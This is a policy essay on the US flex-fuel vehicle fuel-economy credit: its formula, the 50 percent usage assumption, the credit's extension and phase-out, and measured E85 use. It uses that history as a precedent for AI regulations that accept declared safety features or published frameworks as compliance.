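# Crediting capability instead of use: the US flex-fuel vehicle credit as a precedent for AI regulation

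## Fuel economy standards, flexible-fuel vehicles and what a rule can count

From model year 1993 to model year 2019, US carmakers could raise their measured fuel economy by building vehicles able to run on E85, a fuel that is mostly ethanol. They received this credit whether or not owners ever bought E85. By 2002 about 1.2 million of these vehicles were on American roads and, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Effects of the Alternative Motor Fuels Act CAFE Incentives Policy* (2002), they ran almost exclusively on gasoline. The three federal agencies that conducted the review could not determine how the credit had affected the country's petroleum use.

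Legislators writing rules for artificial intelligence have faced a version of this problem. Some AI rules reduce a company's duties, or treat it as compliant, because it has published a safety document, passed a test or declared a feature. The comparison with the flex-fuel credit has to be justified case by case. But the credit's calculations are public and its history is documented over many years, and both are still rare in AI regulation.

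### How the fleet average works

American cars of the 1960s were large and fuel was cheap. In 1973 the Organization of Petroleum Exporting Countries sharply raised the price of crude oil. Car sales fell, and a long period of slow growth and inflation followed. Congress responded with the Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975, which created Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) standards for the average miles per gallon (mpg) of each carmaker's new fleet. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, sets most of the standards. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs the tests and calculates the averages. Congress itself set the first major target, 27.5 mpg for passenger cars by model year 1985.

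Light trucks have their own, lower standard. NHTSA's *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2025), a proposal to loosen the program, attributes the near-disappearance of the station wagon to that split. Station wagons counted as cars, while the minivans and crossovers that replaced them counted as trucks. So carmakers were redesigning their products around the rule's categories for reasons unrelated to ethanol.

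Because the standard applies to the fleet, a company can sell a vehicle that burns a lot of fuel as long as others pull the average up. The average is not the ordinary kind, though. For passenger cars, the formula in the U.S. Code's *Calculation of average fuel economy* divides the number of cars by a sum of fractions, one for each model:

fleet average = total cars ÷ (cars of model A ÷ mpg of A + cars of model B ÷ mpg of B + …)

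Suppose a carmaker sells one car rated at 20 mpg and one rated at 40. Their ordinary average is 30 mpg, but CAFE uses the harmonic mean, 2 ÷ (1/20 + 1/40), or 26.7 mpg. This matches the fuel the cars burn when driven the same distance. Over 100 miles each, the first burns 5 gallons and the second 2.5, so together they travel 200 miles on 7.5 gallons, or 26.7 mpg. CAFE also weights the average by sales, so if the company sells three 20-mpg cars for every 40-mpg car, its average drops to 22.9 mpg.

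Under a harmonic mean, improving the least efficient vehicles raises the average most. Raising the 20-mpg car to 25 lifts the two-car average to 30.8, while raising the 40-mpg car to 45 lifts it only to 27.7. To reach an average of 30 by improving only the better car, a company would have to get it to 60 mpg. A company could also reach its target if the law assigned some of its models a much higher fuel economy figure. The flex-fuel credit did this with a formula that assumed each vehicle did half its driving on the alternative fuel, though the total gain was capped.

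A carmaker that beats the standard earns credits. Under the current U.S. Code, it can apply them to any of the three model years before the year it earned them, or to any of the five after. Carmakers have also been able to buy credits from one another, but NHTSA proposed ending this trade starting with model year 2028.

A company with too few credits owed a penalty for each tenth of a mile per gallon it fell short, multiplied by the number of vehicles in its fleet. The eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, lists a rate of $5.50 for model years before 2019, rising in steps to $17 for 2024. *Congress Eliminates Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) Penalties*, by the law firm Sidley, gives the example of a fleet of 100,000 vehicles that misses the standard by one mile per gallon, which at the $17 rate costs its maker $17 million. Some carmakers chose to pay rather than comply,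 and penalties for model years 2011 through 2020 totaled more than $1.1 billion.

The penalty also set a rough price for any credit. At $5.50 per vehicle for each tenth of a mile per gallon, a company that fell one mile per gallon short on a million vehicles owed $55 million, so it would have made sense to close the gap by any means that cost less.

Congress removed that incentive in 2025 by cutting the penalty rate, which the U.S. Code's *Civil penalties* now gives as $0.00. The standards remain law, but carmakers no longer face a fine under that clause for missing them. The flex-fuel credit dates from the period when they did. NHTSA's *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026), the final rule signed in September 2026, also resets the standards for model years 2022 to 2031 at much lower levels. Regulators expect an average of 34.9 mpg by 2031, against an earlier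 projection of 50.4, according to CBS News' *Trump administration rolls back Biden-era fuel economy standards* (2026).

### Cars waiting for pumps, pumps waiting for cars

E85 is a blend of gasoline and up to 85 percent ethanol. A flexible-fuel vehicle (FFV) runs on gasoline, E85 or any mixture of the two from a single tank. The FFV became the industry's favorite way to earn the credit partly because carmakers can adapt a gasoline design cheaply and drivers notice little difference between the fuels.

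By the 1980s, Congress wanted to replace some petroleum with other fuels as well as conserve it. Carmakers said they would build vehicles for those fuels if drivers had somewhere to fill them, but fuel companies said they would build the stations once there were enough vehicles to justify the expense.

A station owner with a dozen flexible-fuel vehicles in the neighborhood had no business case for selling E85. The U.S. Department of Transportation cites studies showing that a station needs at least 200 steady customers for any one grade of fuel to cover its costs. Converting an existing tank and pump to E85 cost between $5,000 and $30,000, and a new underground tank with its pump cost $50,000 to $70,000.

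The Alternative Motor Fuels Act of 1988 was an attempt to break the standoff by rewarding carmakers. It offered better CAFE scores for vehicles that could run on methanol, ethanol or natural gas, either exclusively or alongside gasoline or diesel. Congress presumably chose carmakers because it already regulated them through a numerical score, so it could reward them in miles per gallon without spending public money. The stations were supposed to follow once the vehicles were on the road.

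The plan's weak point was that FFVs did not need E85. The owner of a car that runs only on natural gas has to buy natural gas, but the owner of an FFV can always buy conventional fuel instead. A vehicle's ability to use E85 therefore did not mean that it would, and each FFV brought E85 stations only a possible customer. The U.S. Department of Transportation attributed the slow growth of E85 stations partly to this. E85 was also usually more expensive once drivers allowed for its lower energy content, and many owners did not know that their vehicles could use it.

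### Capability, use and effect

A regulator could count three things about a flexible-fuel pickup whose owner only ever fills it with gasoline.

The first is its *nominal capability*, which is what the product can do as built or declared, whether or not anyone uses that capability. The pickup can burn E85, so it gets a full score. This is easy to verify because the carmaker knows which fuel system it installed and how many trucks it sold, and an inspector can check both before the truck leaves the lot.

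*Actual use* is how often the capability operates once people have the product. For this pickup, that is never. Finding this out requires tracking the fuel after the sale, through station records, surveys of owners or equipment in the truck. Using equipment in the truck has become realistic only fairly recently. The National Academies' *Assessment of Technologies for Improving Light-Duty Vehicle Fuel Economy* (2021), a review by the scientific body that advises the US government, notes that most vehicles now monitor their own fuel consumption and recommends that regulators collect such data on a large scale.

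*Effect* is the change in the outcome that the rule is meant to improve, compared with having no credit. A truck that never burns E85 replaces no gasoline, but it can still have an effect because it earns its maker a credit. The maker could use that credit to sell heavier or more powerful vehicles in the rest of its fleet than the standard would otherwise have allowed, in which case the unused capability increased gasoline consumption. Or the company might have built exactly the same vehicles anyway and paid the penalty, in which case the credit mainly reduced its fine.

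The U.S. Department of Transportation considered both accounts but could not tell which was true, because nobody could observe what carmakers would have done without the credit. The National Academies leaned towards the first account when writing about the similar credits in EPA's greenhouse gas rules, saying that such credits probably raise emissions in the short term because they weaken the standard carmakers have to meet.

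Each quantity is harder to observe than the one before, which explains why legislators tend to choose the first. An inspection is enough to determine the first, while the second requires monitoring after the sale and the third requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise.

The U.S. Department of Transportation made a respectable case for crediting capability alone. It argued that a fleet able to burn E85 has value even while it runs on gasoline, since drivers would have an alternative in a shortage and the vehicles might eventually lead more stations to sell E85. Like insurance, that capability can be worth having even when it isn't used. But this doesn't justify a formula that scores a vehicle as if it already did half its driving on E85.

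The problem also arises with technologies unrelated to ethanol. EPA began giving fuel economy adjustments for stop-start systems, which shut off the engine when a vehicle halts, because the standard laboratory tests could not measure their benefit. NHTSA now says that drivers frequently deactivate the system when they can, which cancels the saving. This is less solid evidence than the E85 record, because NHTSA was arguing for weaker standards at the time and "frequently" is not a measured rate, but the mechanism is the same. The National Academies raise a similar doubt about actively cooled seats, which save fuel only if occupants turn down the air conditioning.

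### The AI terms

A *compliance credit* is a better compliance score, or relief from a duty, that a firm earns for having or doing something. AI rules seldom award points as CAFE does, so the form to look for in them is relief from a duty.

An AI *model* is a program whose behavior comes from a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts during training on data. People usually use a model through a product built around it, which adds standing instructions, filters that block certain requests, tools such as a web browser, and perhaps a monitor that flags suspicious activity. The model is roughly like the engine in a car. Many safety features are part of the surrounding product, so a company can add or remove them without changing the model.

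The *developer* is the organization that trains the model, and the *deployer* is the one that uses it, in a product for customers or in its own operations. One company can be both. When they are different, the deployer is often in a similar position to the FFV's owner, free to leave a feature unused. The parallel is weaker when the developer runs the model on its own servers, because it can then see much of how the model is used, while no carmaker in the 1990s could see which fuel owners put in their tanks. A developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download is closer to the carmaker's position.

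An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Testers might give a model a hundred hacking tasks on practice networks and count how many it completes, or send it requests for help with a crime and count the refusals. The result describes one version of the model under one set of conditions. Fuel economy tests have long had the same limitation. According to the National Academies, EPA proposed in 1984 to cut the mpg figures it gave the public by about 15 percent on average because drivers were not matching the laboratory results. The laboratory figures still counted for compliance with fuel economy standards.

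A *safety framework* is a developer's published account of how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. It typically lists the dangers the company is watching for, such as help with biological weapons, and the protections it will add if evaluations show that a model is close to posing them. Anyone can check that the document exists. It is harder to learn whether staff followed it for a particular release, and harder still to learn whether following it made anyone safer.

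*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The largest models take more than 10^25 FLOP. Some laws use a compute threshold to decide which developers have heavier duties, because compute is a convenient single number that roughly tracks a model's abilities. A *low* count spares a developer those duties, and the developer usually does the counting.

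A safety filter in an AI model could raise the same problem as the pickup. A developer might declare that its model has a filter that blocks requests for weapon designs, and a regulator might accept the declaration as meeting a duty. An inspector could find the filter in the code, but some deployers may have switched it off, and others may run it in a form that users can get around in an afternoon. An AI rule that accepts a declared feature therefore still needs evidence that the feature operates.

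## How to find what a rule counts: the flex-fuel credit worked through

The flex-fuel credit is easier to take apart than most compliance credits, because Congress wrote its assumptions into the statute as numbers. The formula, in the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation § 32905*, starts with two laboratory results for each model, its mileage on gasoline and its mileage on E85, and combines them in two steps:

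credited E85 mpg = measured E85 mpg ÷ 0.15

score = 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ gasoline mpg + 0.5 ÷ credited E85 mpg)

The second line is a harmonic mean, like the fleet average, and gives each fuel half the weight. A car that gets 25 mpg on gasoline and 15 mpg on E85 has a credited E85 mileage of 15 ÷ 0.15, or 100 mpg. Half of 1/25 is 0.02 and half of 1/100 is 0.005. They add up to 0.025, and 1 ÷ 0.025 is 40, so the car counts as 40 mpg in the fleet average.

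The formula's 40 mpg is correct for a driver who splits the miles evenly between gasoline and E85. Over 100 miles, the 50 gasoline miles burn 2 gallons. The 50 E85 miles burn 3.33 gallons of E85, of which 15 percent, or half a gallon, is gasoline. That makes 2.5 gallons of gasoline for 100 miles, or 40 mpg.

### Which number is a claim of fact

The credit depends on the 0.15 divisor, the half weights, and a cap on how much a carmaker's fleet could gain. It helps to ask what evidence could prove each number wrong.

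The 0.15 is mostly a decision to count petroleum and ignore everything else in the tank, so very little could prove it wrong. The decision was defensible because Congress wanted to reduce oil imports. Without the divisor, the same car would score 18.75 mpg, well below its gasoline mileage, because a gallon of E85 holds less energy than a gallon of gasoline. The 0.15 is better understood as the discount Congress was willing to give fuels it favored than as a measurement. It looks like a measurement because E85 can be as little as 15 percent gasoline, but Congress used it for other fuels too. Natural gas contains no gasoline, yet the amount equivalent to a gallon also counts as 0.15 gallon of fuel, so a car that runs only on natural gas and travels 25 miles on 100 cubic feet scores 203 mpg. In 2007 Congress gave the same value to B20, a biodiesel blend that is 80 percent ordinary diesel.

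Congress also chose to cap the credit. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation § 32906*, EPA applies the cap by calculating a carmaker's average fuel economy twice, once with the credit and once as if every FFV ran only on conventional fuel. The difference between the two averages cannot exceed the cap, which was 1.2 mpg for most of the credit's life. NHTSA's *Automotive Fuel Economy Manufacturing Incentives for Alternative Fueled Vehicles* (2004) quotes the Senate committee behind the 1988 bill, which wanted a limit because it saw the dual-fuel car as "a transitional vehicle that might often operate on gasoline." So the cap limited the damage to the fuel economy program to what Congress was prepared to risk.

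The half weights are a *usage factor*, the share of operation a rule assumes takes place in the credited mode. Anyone could have checked that assumption against fuel sales or a survey of drivers, but the formula had no step for doing so. The National Academies' *Federal Fuel Economy Standards Program Should Be Retooled* (2001) reported that FFVs were using ethanol less than 1 percent of the time. With weights of 0.99 for gasoline and 0.01 for ethanol, the 40-mpg car scores 25.2 mpg, so nearly all of its 15-mpg gain came from the assumed usage factor.

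The half weights may well have begun as a subsidy written in miles per gallon. The Senate committee's remark suggests that at least some members of Congress never believed the 50 percent figure. That could make it beside the point to call the weights false, but a subsidy still needs some argument for its size, and nothing in the formula explains why the figure should be a half and not a tenth. Carmakers could also use the subsidy to make up for real shortfalls in mileage, so its size determined how much extra gasoline the rest of the fleet could burn.

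A usage factor can be implicit in a rule. If a law excuses an AI developer from a duty because the developer has published a safety framework, the law in effect applies a usage factor of 100 percent, as if staff followed the framework every time. An implicit factor like this is harder to notice than a 0.5 in a formula.

The law's conditions for the credit concerned the vehicle. An FFV had to travel at least 200 miles on a tank of the alternative fuel and be at least as energy-efficient on that fuel as on gasoline. When the American Council for an Energy-Efficient Economy (ACEEE), a research and advocacy group, questioned whether some models passed the efficiency test, NHTSA explained that it had divided the mileage on each fuel by the energy in a gallon of that fuel, compared the results and concluded that the vehicles qualified. Regulators were thus fairly careful about nominal capability.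 The condition closest to actual use was a label on the fuel compartment telling owners about the second fuel, and carmakers did not have to attach it until September 2006.

### A fleet that complies on paper

Suppose a carmaker builds 100,000 light trucks that average 20 mpg in a year when the light-truck standard is 20.7 mpg. It misses the standard by 0.7 mpg. At $5.50 per tenth of an mpg per vehicle, it owes $38.50 a truck, or $3.85 million in total.

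Now suppose it makes some of those trucks flexible-fuel, with a mileage of 15 on E85. Each of these scores 1 ÷ (0.5/20 + 0.5/100), or 33.3 mpg. If *s* is the share of flexible-fuel trucks, the fleet meets the standard when

(1 − *s*) ÷ 20 + *s* ÷ 33.3 = 1 ÷ 20.7

which gives *s* = 0.085. About 8,500 flexible-fuel trucks close the gap. NHTSA put the average cost of adding the capability at $100 to $200 per vehicle, so the whole job costs between $0.85 million and $1.7 million, less than half the penalty. If none of the owners buys E85, the 100,000 trucks burn exactly as much gasoline as before.

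This is an *offsetting credit*, which can make up for a shortfall elsewhere in the firm's obligations. Each flexible-fuel truck in the example saves the company about $455 in penalties. That is between the two values per vehicle in a 2000 Oak Ridge National Laboratory study cited by the U.S. Department of Transportation, which were $550 and, after an adjustment for the penalties companies had actually paid, $319. The study's estimate of the equipment cost, $284 per vehicle, is higher than the example's. Even at that cost, the carmaker in the example would spend $2.4 million to avoid a $3.85 million fine.

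The result depends almost entirely on the usage factor. If the formula had assumed 1 percent of driving on E85, each flexible-fuel truck would have been rated at 20.2 mpg, and the company would have missed the standard even if it had converted all 100,000 trucks.

Real fleets came close to the example. According to mid-year figures from the U.S. Department of Transportation, DaimlerChrysler's domestic light trucks for model year 1999 averaged 19.80 mpg without the credit and 20.74 with it, against a standard of 20.7. The credit raised the average for Ford's trucks from 19.84 to 20.41, which left the company a smaller gap to cover in some other way.

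FFVs made up none of the light trucks the industry built in model year 1997, 2.3 percent in 1998, 6.2 percent in 1999 and 7.6 percent in 2000. The 2000 figure is close to the 8.5 percent in the example, but partly by luck, because the industry total combines companies that built many FFVs with companies that built none. Alcohol fuels also corroded engine parts, and engineers did not solve that problem for ethanol until 1997, which is a second explanation for the timing.

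The carmakers' motive is less open to doubt, because they told regulators that the credit was a major factor in their decision to build FFVs in large numbers. Buyer demand had little to do with it. Carmakers fitted the equipment to every vehicle of certain models with certain engines, often at no extra charge, so people shopping for a minivan could get a flexible-fuel one without seeking it out.

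The cap limited how much a company could gain from the credit. In the example, a carmaker reaches the 1.2-mpg limit once about 14 percent of its trucks are flexible-fuel, and any further FFVs earn it no more credit. The U.S. Department of Transportation expected the industry to build up to 1.2 million alternative fuel vehicles a year under a 1.2-mpg cap and about 900,000 under a 0.9-mpg cap.

Congress also prevented regulators from raising the standards to offset the credit. NHTSA had to set each standard at the "maximum feasible" level, so a cheap new way to gain a mile per gallon would normally have led it to raise the standard. But the 1988 act prohibited the agency from counting the credit when it judged what was feasible. Representative John Dingell told the House that raising the standards to match would "wipe out the benefits" for carmakers. The prohibition made sense as a way to protect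 the incentive, but it also let carmakers use the credit in place of equal improvements to their engines. From fiscal year 1996 through 2001, Congress went further and barred NHTSA from changing the standards at all.

### The advice to end it

The 1988 act set the credit to run through model year 2004. The Department of Transportation could then extend it for up to four years, with a lower cap of 0.9 mpg, or publish its reasons for letting it end. Before deciding, the department had to report to Congress on whether the policy had succeeded.

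The first evaluation of the credit came from outside the department, in a review of the whole CAFE program that Congress had requested from the National Academies. A committee of the National Research Council, the Academies' research arm, finished the review in July 2001. The National Research Council's *Executive Summary* concluded that the credit had produced, "if any, a negative effect" on mileage, oil use, emissions and cost. The committee recommended ending the credit, with enough notice to limit the financial harm to carmakers.

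The National Academies dropped the words "if any" from their press release and wrote that the credits had reduced overall fuel economy. The more careful wording, with "if any", rules out a benefit but allows that the credit may only have spared carmakers some fines and left fuel consumption unchanged.

The committee wanted carmakers to be able to sell one another the credits they earned by beating the standard, because a company would then have a reason to keep improving after it had met its own target. But it objected to a credit that didn't require any improvement in mileage. The committee's chair, the economist Paul Portney, said that elected officials should decide how strict the standards are, and that the program's defects needed fixing regardless.

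The committee released its findings on July 30, 2001. Three days later the House of Representatives passed an energy bill that would have extended the credit through model year 2008 and kept the cap at 1.2 mpg.

### How a mixed result became a reason to continue

In March 2002, the U.S. Department of Transportation reported to Congress that the results were mixed. Carmakers had built the vehicles, but only 121 of the country's 176,000 filling stations sold E85, and the department thought the credit might have slightly increased petroleum use. It suggested that Congress consider other designs, including one that tied the credit to the vehicles' actual use of alternative fuel, but it did not recommend ending the program.

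NHTSA could not carry out that suggestion because the half weights were in the statute. It could only extend the credit or let it expire, and it chose to extend it. In its proposal that same month, *Automotive Fuel Economy Manufacturing Incentives for Alternative Fuel Vehicles*, the agency admitted that the program might be having "some negative energy effects." It argued that carmakers would probably cut production of FFVs without the credit, and that four more years would give other programs time to build up the fuel supply.

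Ford, General Motors and DaimlerChrysler supported the extension, as did ethanol and corn growers' groups, the governors of Kansas, Missouri, New Mexico and Wisconsin, and many senators and representatives. They argued that the vehicles had only just arrived in large numbers, and that ending the credit would waste the money already spent on them.

The credit's opponents included environmental and consumer groups such as the Sierra Club, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), the Union of Concerned Scientists and Public Citizen. They argued that the credit let carmakers sell less fuel-efficient vehicles and did almost nothing to increase ethanol use.

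Linking the credit to use appealed to some on both sides of the debate. Four of the opposing groups, including ACEEE and the Sierra Club, wanted to end the program unless the government could tie it to the fuel vehicles used. Senator Tom Daschle of South Dakota, who supported the extension, wrote that the measure of success should include "the actual use of alternative fuels by those vehicles." In 2003 the Energy Future Coalition, an alliance of business, labor and environmental figures, recommended keeping the credit but changing it so that drivers used more alternative fuel.

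NHTSA extended the credit in February 2004 for model years 2005 to 2008, with a cap of 0.9 mpg. Its main argument was that Congress must have meant the extension for a program that had started to work but hadn't finished, as was the case in 2004. The agency reasoned that if drivers were already using a lot of E85, the credit would have achieved its purpose and could end, and if carmakers had built no flex-fuel vehicles, there would be nothing to continue.

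This is a reasonable reading of why Congress would allow an extension at all, but it is a very weak test of the policy. Under that test, low E85 use counts in favor of the credit as long as carmakers keep building FFVs, which the credit itself guarantees. NRDC argued that NHTSA had to weigh energy conservation and environmental harm before deciding. NHTSA answered that Congress had required it to consider those matters in its report but had set no criteria for the decision itself.

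The agency also pointed to growth in the number of E85 stations, which had reached 182 by January 2004. But the number of FFVs had grown faster, from about 1.2 million to 3.4 million. As a result, the number of FFVs per E85 station had risen from roughly 10,000 at the time of the 2002 report to nearly 19,000.

NHTSA's best argument was still that an E85-capable fleet would provide insurance against an oil shock. ACEEE and NRDC replied that a crisis would arrive faster than anyone could build ethanol plants. NRDC added that refiners could blend the available ethanol into ordinary gasoline at 10 percent, which conventional cars can burn. NHTSA conceded that ethanol production was unlikely to grow much within six months to a year, but thought FFVs would be useful in a longer shortage.

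The production and fuel-use figures support NRDC's argument. American plants were producing about 3.6 billion gallons of ethanol a year. The U.S. Department of Transportation projected that highway vehicles would use about 164 billion gallons of gasoline and diesel in 2001. Even if gasoline made up only half of that, conventional cars could have used about 8 billion gallons of ethanol in 10 percent blends, more than twice what the industry made. FFVs would have been needed only if ethanol production had grown several times over during a crisis.

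NHTSA classed the rule as economically significant because the less efficient vehicles it allowed might add more than $100 million a year to the nation's fuel bill. It also estimated that the credit would save the three big carmakers between $34 and $85 per light truck, because they could improve their conventional vehicles less. That estimate depends on carmakers using the credit to relax their efforts, which the agency had said in 2002 it could not establish.

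Three weeks earlier, the Department of Energy had declined to make private companies and local governments buy alternative fuel vehicles for their fleets, partly because it had no assurance that the vehicles would run on alternative fuel. The law allowed such a mandate only if the department found that it would help achieve a national target for replacing petroleum. NHTSA had much the same evidence about what drivers put in their tanks, but it didn't have to find that its program would work.

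### From extension to phase-out

Congress soon overrode NHTSA's lower cap. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 continued the credit through model year 2010 with a 1.2-mpg cap and moved the optional extension, with its 0.9-mpg cap, to model years 2011 through 2014. In 2007, the Energy Independence and Security Act dropped the 0.9-mpg period and set a schedule for ending the credit.

| Decision | Model years | Most the credit could add to a fleet's average |
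|---|---|---|
| Alternative Motor Fuels Act, 1988 | 1993–2004 | 1.2 mpg |
| NHTSA extension, 2004 | 2005–2008 | 0.9 mpg |
| Energy Policy Act, 2005 | 1993–2010 | 1.2 mpg |
| | 2011–2014, if regulators extended the credit | 0.9 mpg |
| Energy Independence and Security Act, 2007 | 1993–2014 | 1.2 mpg |
| | 2015 | 1.0 mpg |
| | 2016 | 0.8 mpg |
| | 2017 | 0.6 mpg |
| | 2018 | 0.4 mpg |
| | 2019 | 0.2 mpg |
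| | After 2019 | 0 |

Congress ended the credit by shrinking the cap, without changing the usage factor. The U.S. Code still gives each fuel a weight of one half for FFVs built through model year 2019, eighteen years after the National Academies reported that alternative fuel's real share was below 1 percent. The 2007 act also repealed the requirement to study whether the policy had succeeded.

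## How to measure use and effect: what the flex-fuel credit changed

### Gallons per vehicle

Fuel sales are the simplest check on the credit's assumption that FFVs did half their driving on E85. The U.S. Department of Transportation estimated that E85 sales in 2000 contained as much energy as 3.3 million gallons of gasoline. That is 2.75 gallons for each of the roughly 1.2 million FFVs. A truck that gets 20 mpg and travels 12,000 miles a year needs 600 gallons, so E85 supplied less than half a percent of an average FFV's fuel.

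This figure is rough, because carmakers had sold about half of those vehicles in model year 2000 and many had been on the road for only part of the year. Counting only half the fleet gives 5.5 gallons a vehicle, which is still under 1 percent.

The department also gave growth rates, which are accurate but much less informative. E85 use rose by 16,400 percent between 1992 and 2000, but it started at only about 20,000 gallons. Alternative fuels as a group grew three times as fast as gasoline and diesel, but most of that alternative fuel was propane, which did not qualify for the credit. About 300,000 propane vehicles, most of them in fleets, used 250 million gasoline-equivalent gallons in 2000, or more than 800 gallons each. There were a quarter as many propane vehicles as FFVs, yet they used about 75 times as much alternative fuel without the CAFE credit. Their owners had presumably chosen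 propane deliberately, while most FFV owners had chosen a minivan or a pickup for reasons other than its ability to run on E85.

The number of FFVs went on growing. Brattle Group's *Peeking Over the Blendwall* (2017), a consultancy's analysis of federal ethanol targets, counted about 19.6 million of them in 2016, along with about 3,100 stations selling E85. EPA's *Technical Memorandum Describing Potential Methods for Determining the Weighting Factor (F-Factor)* (2020) estimated how much E85 they were using:

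| Year | E85 consumed (million gallons) | E85 as a share of the energy FFVs used |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 166–186 | 1.0–1.1% |
| 2016 | 192–205 | 1.1–1.2% |
| 2017 | 204–239 | 1.3–1.5% |
| 2018 | 225–306 | 1.4–1.9% |
| 2019 | 224–261 | 1.3–1.6% |

In 2016 the average flex-fuel vehicle used about 10 gallons of E85, equivalent to 7 gallons of gasoline. That was more than double the figure for 2000, but still tiny compared with the roughly 690 gallons of fuel each vehicle burned in a year.

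EPA had to estimate these quantities because nobody recorded what went into each tank. It calculated the low estimates by extrapolating from actual sales in six states to the whole country, and the high ones from the average discount on E85 and an earlier finding about how sales respond to discounts. The two estimates differ by 81 million gallons for 2018, the peak year. EPA also believed the government's production statistics were too low, since they leave out smaller blending facilities and E85 made with certain kinds of gasoline.

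The data on use were poor but good enough to test the formula, because the share was far below the 50 percent the formula assumed, whether it was 1.4 or 1.9 percent.

### Why drivers kept buying gasoline

A government survey in April 2000 found that gasoline cost an average of $1.52 a gallon, while enough E85 to provide the same energy cost $1.80. For the truck that needs 600 gallons of gasoline a year, running entirely on E85 would have cost $168 more a year.

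Drivers would not have seen that difference on the station's sign. The U.S. Department of Transportation calculated that a vehicle needs 1.4 gallons of E85 to replace one gallon of gasoline, so a price of $1.80 for those 1.4 gallons means about $1.29 per gallon of E85. E85 therefore looked 15 percent cheaper per gallon than gasoline, although the amount needed to replace a gallon of gasoline cost 18 percent more.

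Soren Anderson's *The Demand for Ethanol as a Gasoline Substitute* (2010) examined how drivers with a pump nearby respond to such prices. Anderson, an economist at Michigan State University, analyzed nearly 5,000 monthly records of prices and sales from more than 200 Minnesota stations between 1997 and 2006. The state was unusually well supplied because it required 10 percent ethanol in all gasoline and almost every fuel terminal there could provide E85.

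In Anderson's model, each household switches between gasoline and E85 at its own relative price. On average, an FFV travels about 1.35 times as far on a gallon of gasoline as on a gallon of E85, so a household that cares only about cost should switch to E85 once it is about 25 percent cheaper per gallon. If every household cared only about cost, E85 sales would jump at that discount and hardly respond to price changes at other discounts.

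The sales records showed a much more gradual response. Households switched at discounts between zero and 25 percent, which means many were willing to pay more per mile for ethanol. Anderson suggests that they valued its perceived environmental and social benefits. On average, a 1 percent rise in the price of E85 relative to gasoline reduced sales by 2.5 to 3.5 percent.

Price alone can't explain why E85 use was so low in 2000. At a 15 percent discount, some Minnesotans would have bought it, and if drivers elsewhere were similar, some of them would have too. But only about one American station in 1,450 sold E85, and most of those were in the Midwest, while carmakers sold FFVs nationwide. Twenty years later, EPA still considered the number of stations the main influence on E85 sales and price a smaller one. By June 2020, 3,858 stations sold the fuel, about 2.6 percent of the total.

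Owners' ignorance of the feature also kept use down, but the U.S. Department of Transportation gave no figure for it, so its effect is hard to judge.

The department estimated that American plants could have supplied about 400 million gallons of ethanol for FFVs in 2000, after meeting the demand for ordinary gasoline blends. FFVs used about 1 percent of that, so a shortage of ethanol does not explain why they used so little.

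These causes are all external to the vehicle. The same pickup might run partly on E85 in Minneapolis and never use it in Maine, and its owner might switch fuels when prices changed.

### The 100,000 trucks on the road

We can measure the credit's effect using the carmaker from the earlier example. It builds 100,000 trucks that average 20 mpg, below the standard of 20.7 mpg, and closes the gap on paper by making 8,500 of them flexible-fuel.

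If each truck covers 12,000 miles a year, the fleet travels 1.2 billion miles and burns 60 million gallons. If the company had made its trucks efficient enough to meet the standard, they would burn about 58 million. The credit let the company skip that improvement, so the fleet burns about 2 million more gallons a year.

In return, at the 2000 rate of 2.75 gallons of E85 a vehicle, the 8,500 FFVs replaced about 23,000 gallons of gasoline, or slightly less once we subtract the gasoline in the E85. Each FFV allowed the rest of the fleet to burn roughly 240 gallons more than it would have at the standard, nearly 90 times what the FFV itself replaced.

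The 8,500 trucks could have made up for this by running on E85 half the time. They would then have traveled 51 million miles a year on it, avoiding 2.55 million gallons of gasoline. The E85 would have contained about half a million gallons of gasoline, leaving a net saving of 2 million, almost exactly what the company's missing improvement would have saved. The amounts match because the formula splits driving evenly between the two fuels. At any lower rate of E85 use, the trucks would have saved less gasoline than the improvement the credit let the company skip.

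All of this assumes that the company would have improved its trucks without the credit. If it would instead have built the same trucks and paid the $3.85 million fine, the trucks would have averaged 20 mpg with or without the credit. In that case, the credit saved 23,000 gallons of gasoline and cost the government the revenue from the fine.

### The national estimate

The U.S. Department of Transportation did a similar calculation for the whole country, comparing two cases. In the first, it assumed that no carmaker received any credit and that all vehicles ran on conventional fuel. In the second, it assumed that FFVs used E85 for 1 percent of their fuel and that carmakers let the fuel economy of their fleets fall by as much as the credit allowed. Petroleum use from 1996 to 2000 was 772 million gallons higher in the second case, with more than half of the increase in 2000.

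The department called this increase an "upper bound" because it assumed that carmakers used the whole credit to avoid real improvements. It also described the increase as about 1 percent of the petroleum used on American highways over those five years, which appears to be a mistake. By the department's own figures, highway vehicles used about 155 billion gallons in 1999, so 772 million gallons over five years is closer to 0.1 percent. Even the increase in 2000 was about 0.3 percent of that year's use.

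The effect was small partly because the program had barely started. Cars and trucks last for many years, and the department expected carmakers to build far more FFVs. It projected the effect for 2001 to 2008 at several levels of E85 use. The figures below assume that the carmakers already building FFVs earned a credit of 0.9 mpg and would otherwise have made real improvements in fuel economy.

| Share of FFV fuel that is E85 | Change in petroleum use, 2001–2008 | Change in greenhouse gases (million metric tons of carbon equivalent) |
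|---|---|---|
| 1% | +13.6 billion gallons | +42 |
| 25% on average | +7.0 billion gallons | +36 |
| 50% | almost none | +30 |
| 100% | −13.8 billion gallons | +17 |

Petroleum use breaks even at 50 percent, as it did for the 100,000 trucks. Greenhouse gas emissions rise in every case, even if FFVs never use gasoline. The department assumed that the ethanol came from corn, which takes a lot of energy to grow and refine. Replacing gasoline with E85 therefore avoided only about a quarter of the emissions, too little to make up for the less efficient vehicles.

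The credit could therefore have led to widespread use of E85 and still failed by this measure. Research after 2002 made the climate case look even weaker. Estimates cited by Anderson suggest that corn ethanol cuts net carbon dioxide emissions by only about 15 percent compared with gasoline, and that it may increase them if farmers clear land to grow more corn. Corn ethanol was much better at reducing oil use, saving about 0.95 gallons of petroleum for each gallon of gasoline it replaced. Whether E85 use counts as a success depends on whether the rule is meant to reduce emissions or oil use.

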